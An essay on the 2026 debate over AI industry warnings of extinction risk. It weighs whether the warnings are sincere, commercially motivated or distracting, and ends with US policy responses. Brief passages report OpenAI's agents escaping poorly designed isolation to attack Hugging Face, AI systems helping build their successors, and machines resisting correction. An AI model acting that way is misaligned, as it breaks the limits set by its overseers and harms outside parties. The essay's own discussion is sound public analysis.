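On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they wanted the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories wanted a way to slow down if that ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. They were also not rebelling against their managers. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

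Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Prospect magazine found it odd that a junior researcher's posts caused such an uproar when much better-known people had been saying the same thing for years. The next day Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable".

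On 12 September Amodei (2026), the head of Coxon's former company, went further than the employees' statement. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thought more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. Damage on that scale would be disastrous, but it would not be an existential threat.

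Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Others were scornful. Andrew Ng called the fear of extinction "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable, and President Trump called concerns about AI "a hoax". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed predictions of an apocalypse as "complete nonsense", the Financial Express reports. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about extinction and had "zero concerns" about the recent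 incidents.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

Ng also spoke of a "wave of PR", and suggested that the technology industry had used earlier scares to gain publicity and influence regulation. The part about publicity can be set out as follows:

- Customers and investors will pay more for a technology they believe to be immensely powerful.
- Anyone who warns that AI could kill everybody implies that it is immensely powerful.
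- AI companies therefore gain from such warnings, whether or not they are true.
- So we should not believe the warnings.

This argument about trust goes slightly too far in its last step. If you put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, and a company would warn of one whether or not the danger was real, its warning should leave your estimate at 5%. If the company was twice as likely to warn of a real danger as of an imaginary one, your estimate should rise to about 9.5%. A selfish motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it gives you a reason to go below 5% only if companies warn more readily of imaginary dangers than of real ones.

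Some critics think the warnings are insincere, because a company that really feared for humanity would stop building AI. Amodei answers with a version of the race argument, that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian powers. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, but people often sincerely believe what is convenient for them.

Some evidence suggests a commercial motive. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a share offering, and that Elon Musk, who replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", runs a company that had raised $20 billion to build more capable AI. Capacity quotes LeCun as saying that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". AI companies have gained publicity from caution before. In February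 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and the decision made the model famous. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

But LeCun also told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because it terrifies the public. At least one rival seems to agree. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* quotes a leaked memo, apparently by OpenAI's chief revenue officer, that criticised Anthropic's story as "built on fear". A sales executive would be unlikely to make that criticism if fear attracted customers. And a company preparing to sell shares has a duty to tell investors about serious risks, so the warnings in its prospectus may only reflect legal caution.

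If AI companies wanted warnings to serve as advertising, they would also have little reason to silence their staff. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns publicly, The Hill reported. OpenAI whistleblowers made a similar complaint to the US securities regulator that year.

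The warnings are also older than the companies. Joy, Yudkowsky and Bostrom issued theirs when there was no AI product to sell, although Yudkowsky's institute depended on donations. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points out that he was working on AI risks in 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. This is only modest evidence, since he worked at Google at the time and the paper he cites is mostly about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase.

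Warnings deserve more weight when the speaker gives something up to make them. Coxon gave up his job and, according to NDTV, left before his equity had vested. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR, warning that AI systems that build their own successors could become dangerous. OpenAI presumably gave up far more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra than by withholding GPT-2, because it now has paying customers and close competitors. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is true only some of the time.

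Such costs are good evidence that people believe what they say, but not that they are right. LeCun accepts that some of them are sincere. He told Forlini that many suffer from "paranoia" brought on by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and takes extinction risks very seriously. He exaggerates, but worried people probably seek out jobs in AI safety and then work alongside others who share their worry. More than a thousand signatures from four companies are therefore weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements would be.

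### Whether the warnings help the largest companies

Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, thinks that AI companies have no lasting advantage over their competitors and are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". His theory depends on regulation burdening small companies more than large ones. If audits and safety staff cost every AI developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Large companies might therefore welcome rules that raise everyone's costs.

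This charge bears somewhat on trust, but it matters most for policy, and lawmakers can address it. Under a 2025 California law, which Anthropic endorsed, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the start-up in the example would be exempt from them. A rule against publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, would burden small companies much more, because many of them build on weights that others have published.

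On 22 November LeCun wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. But Willison notes that in the same statement Amodei called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's business whether or not it improved safety.

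LeCun's two accounts of Amodei are hard to reconcile. In October he called Amodei "deluded" and, according to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, also "honest". In November he described a scheme to keep control of the technology. Perfil's columnist replies that conviction and business can go together. That is fair, but then we can infer little from the business motive about whether the conviction is true.

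For example, in 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American tobacco company, supported a law that gave the government power to regulate tobacco. Its competitors complained that limits on advertising would make it harder to win smokers away from Marlboro. Philip Morris may have supported the law for that reason, but cigarettes still caused cancer.

The charge is most serious when the companies propose to slow down together. If every developer slows by the same amount, the leaders stay ahead, and competition law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer. A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September accuses the leading AI companies of breaking that law, on the grounds that slower progress makes paid subscriptions less valuable. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. That support would at least let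 someone other than the companies decide how much slowing is necessary. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Amodei told CBS News in November 2025 that he was uncomfortable with a few AI leaders, himself included, making such decisions.

Eisman's theory does not explain the strictest demands, because a prohibition on superintelligence would hurt the leading companies most. More than 50,000 people endorsed a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for such a prohibition, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

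### The sceptics' interests

Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use and would probably lose a lot of money in a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, who thinks competition and liability already give companies enough reason to be careful, runs a company that has published model weights for others to use. Ng manages a fund that invests in AI start-ups. LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs, which is trying to replace language models with a different kind of AI, so he gains if investors think language models are a dead end. Trump wants the United States to beat China.

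Anyone who discounts the warnings because of the speakers' interests would have to discount most of these replies too. Interests are also a poor guide to what people will say. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that were behind OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, yet one supported Amodei and the other did not. A critic could attribute either position to self-interest, since a company that is behind gains if the leaders slow down but loses if it has to slow down as well.

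Governments disagreed even about who would benefit from a slowdown. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said a slowdown would let China win, while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

Some of the sceptics' arguments are strong whether or not readers trust the people making them. LeCun told the broadcaster TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will determine what information people see. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in August. Such control could itself become an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever undo it.

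The linguist Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, who has no AI company to protect, argues that journalists treat people in the industry as authorities, whether enthusiastic or frightened, and put everyone else in a "sceptics box". Her complaint fits the coverage of Coxon, who got more attention than his experience alone would justify. It applies less well to AI Impacts' survey, which probably reached too few people from the leading companies. But campaigners can misuse the survey's results. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median view was roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", although the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but suffer a lasting loss of power.

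### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises their editorial. The objection from Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, concerns only policy. He says that people who regulate for "a future fantasy" neglect the technology in front of them.

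Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as an argument with two premises. Talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate and argue for regulating themselves.
- It allows companies to turn public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for either premise. They point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They also note that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so their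 own motives can be questioned too. Their evidence can be checked without trusting him, but it doesn't settle the matter. Newsom's bills show that lawmakers did not ignore present harms, but lawmakers might have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

An experiment can come closer to answering that, at least for the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various dangers. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines.

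| Rating | First result | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Present harms would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

"Unclear" marks results that could easily be due to chance, given how many effects Hoes and Gilardi tested. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all of them were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by luck. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42, and it did not reappear in the larger experiment in June. In that experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

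This is good evidence that frightening headlines do not make people forget about bias, false information or lost jobs. But participants could rate every danger highly, while a regulator with fifty staff has to choose which ones to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

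How much the two concerns compete also depends on the measure taken. Removing biased material from training data does little to stop a machine from resisting correction, but outside auditors could look for both kinds of problem. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make an existential catastrophe more likely. For example, a country whose citizens no longer believe any news would find it harder to respond to a deadly pandemic.

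Ng complains more narrowly that talk of extinction distracts companies from practical engineering, such as better tests and safeguards. LeCun likewise told Forlini that the isolation of OpenAI's agents was "horribly designed" and the attack on Hugging Face "totally preventable". Better engineering probably would have stopped that attack. But Amodei wanted a slowdown partly to give companies more time for testing and safeguards, so here he and his critics disagree less about what work is needed than about how long it will take.

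### What governments did

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team check that monitoring, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole system.

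Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common auditor or standard testing method. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason not to be too strict. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". If the companies had raised the alarm to get rules that would ruin their competitors, they got little of what they wanted.

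Trump also signed an executive order that day that does bind federal agencies, but it concerns their vocabulary. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The federal government therefore uses the same term for ordinary chatbots and the hypothetical machine that Bostrom feared. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about early February 2027.

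In November Amodei, who had signed the Accord, proposed principles for a binding law. He also opposed any broad federal measure that would override state laws, which Trump had already tried to limit by executive order. TVW described federal policy that month as still voluntary, with developers letting intelligence agencies examine new models before release.
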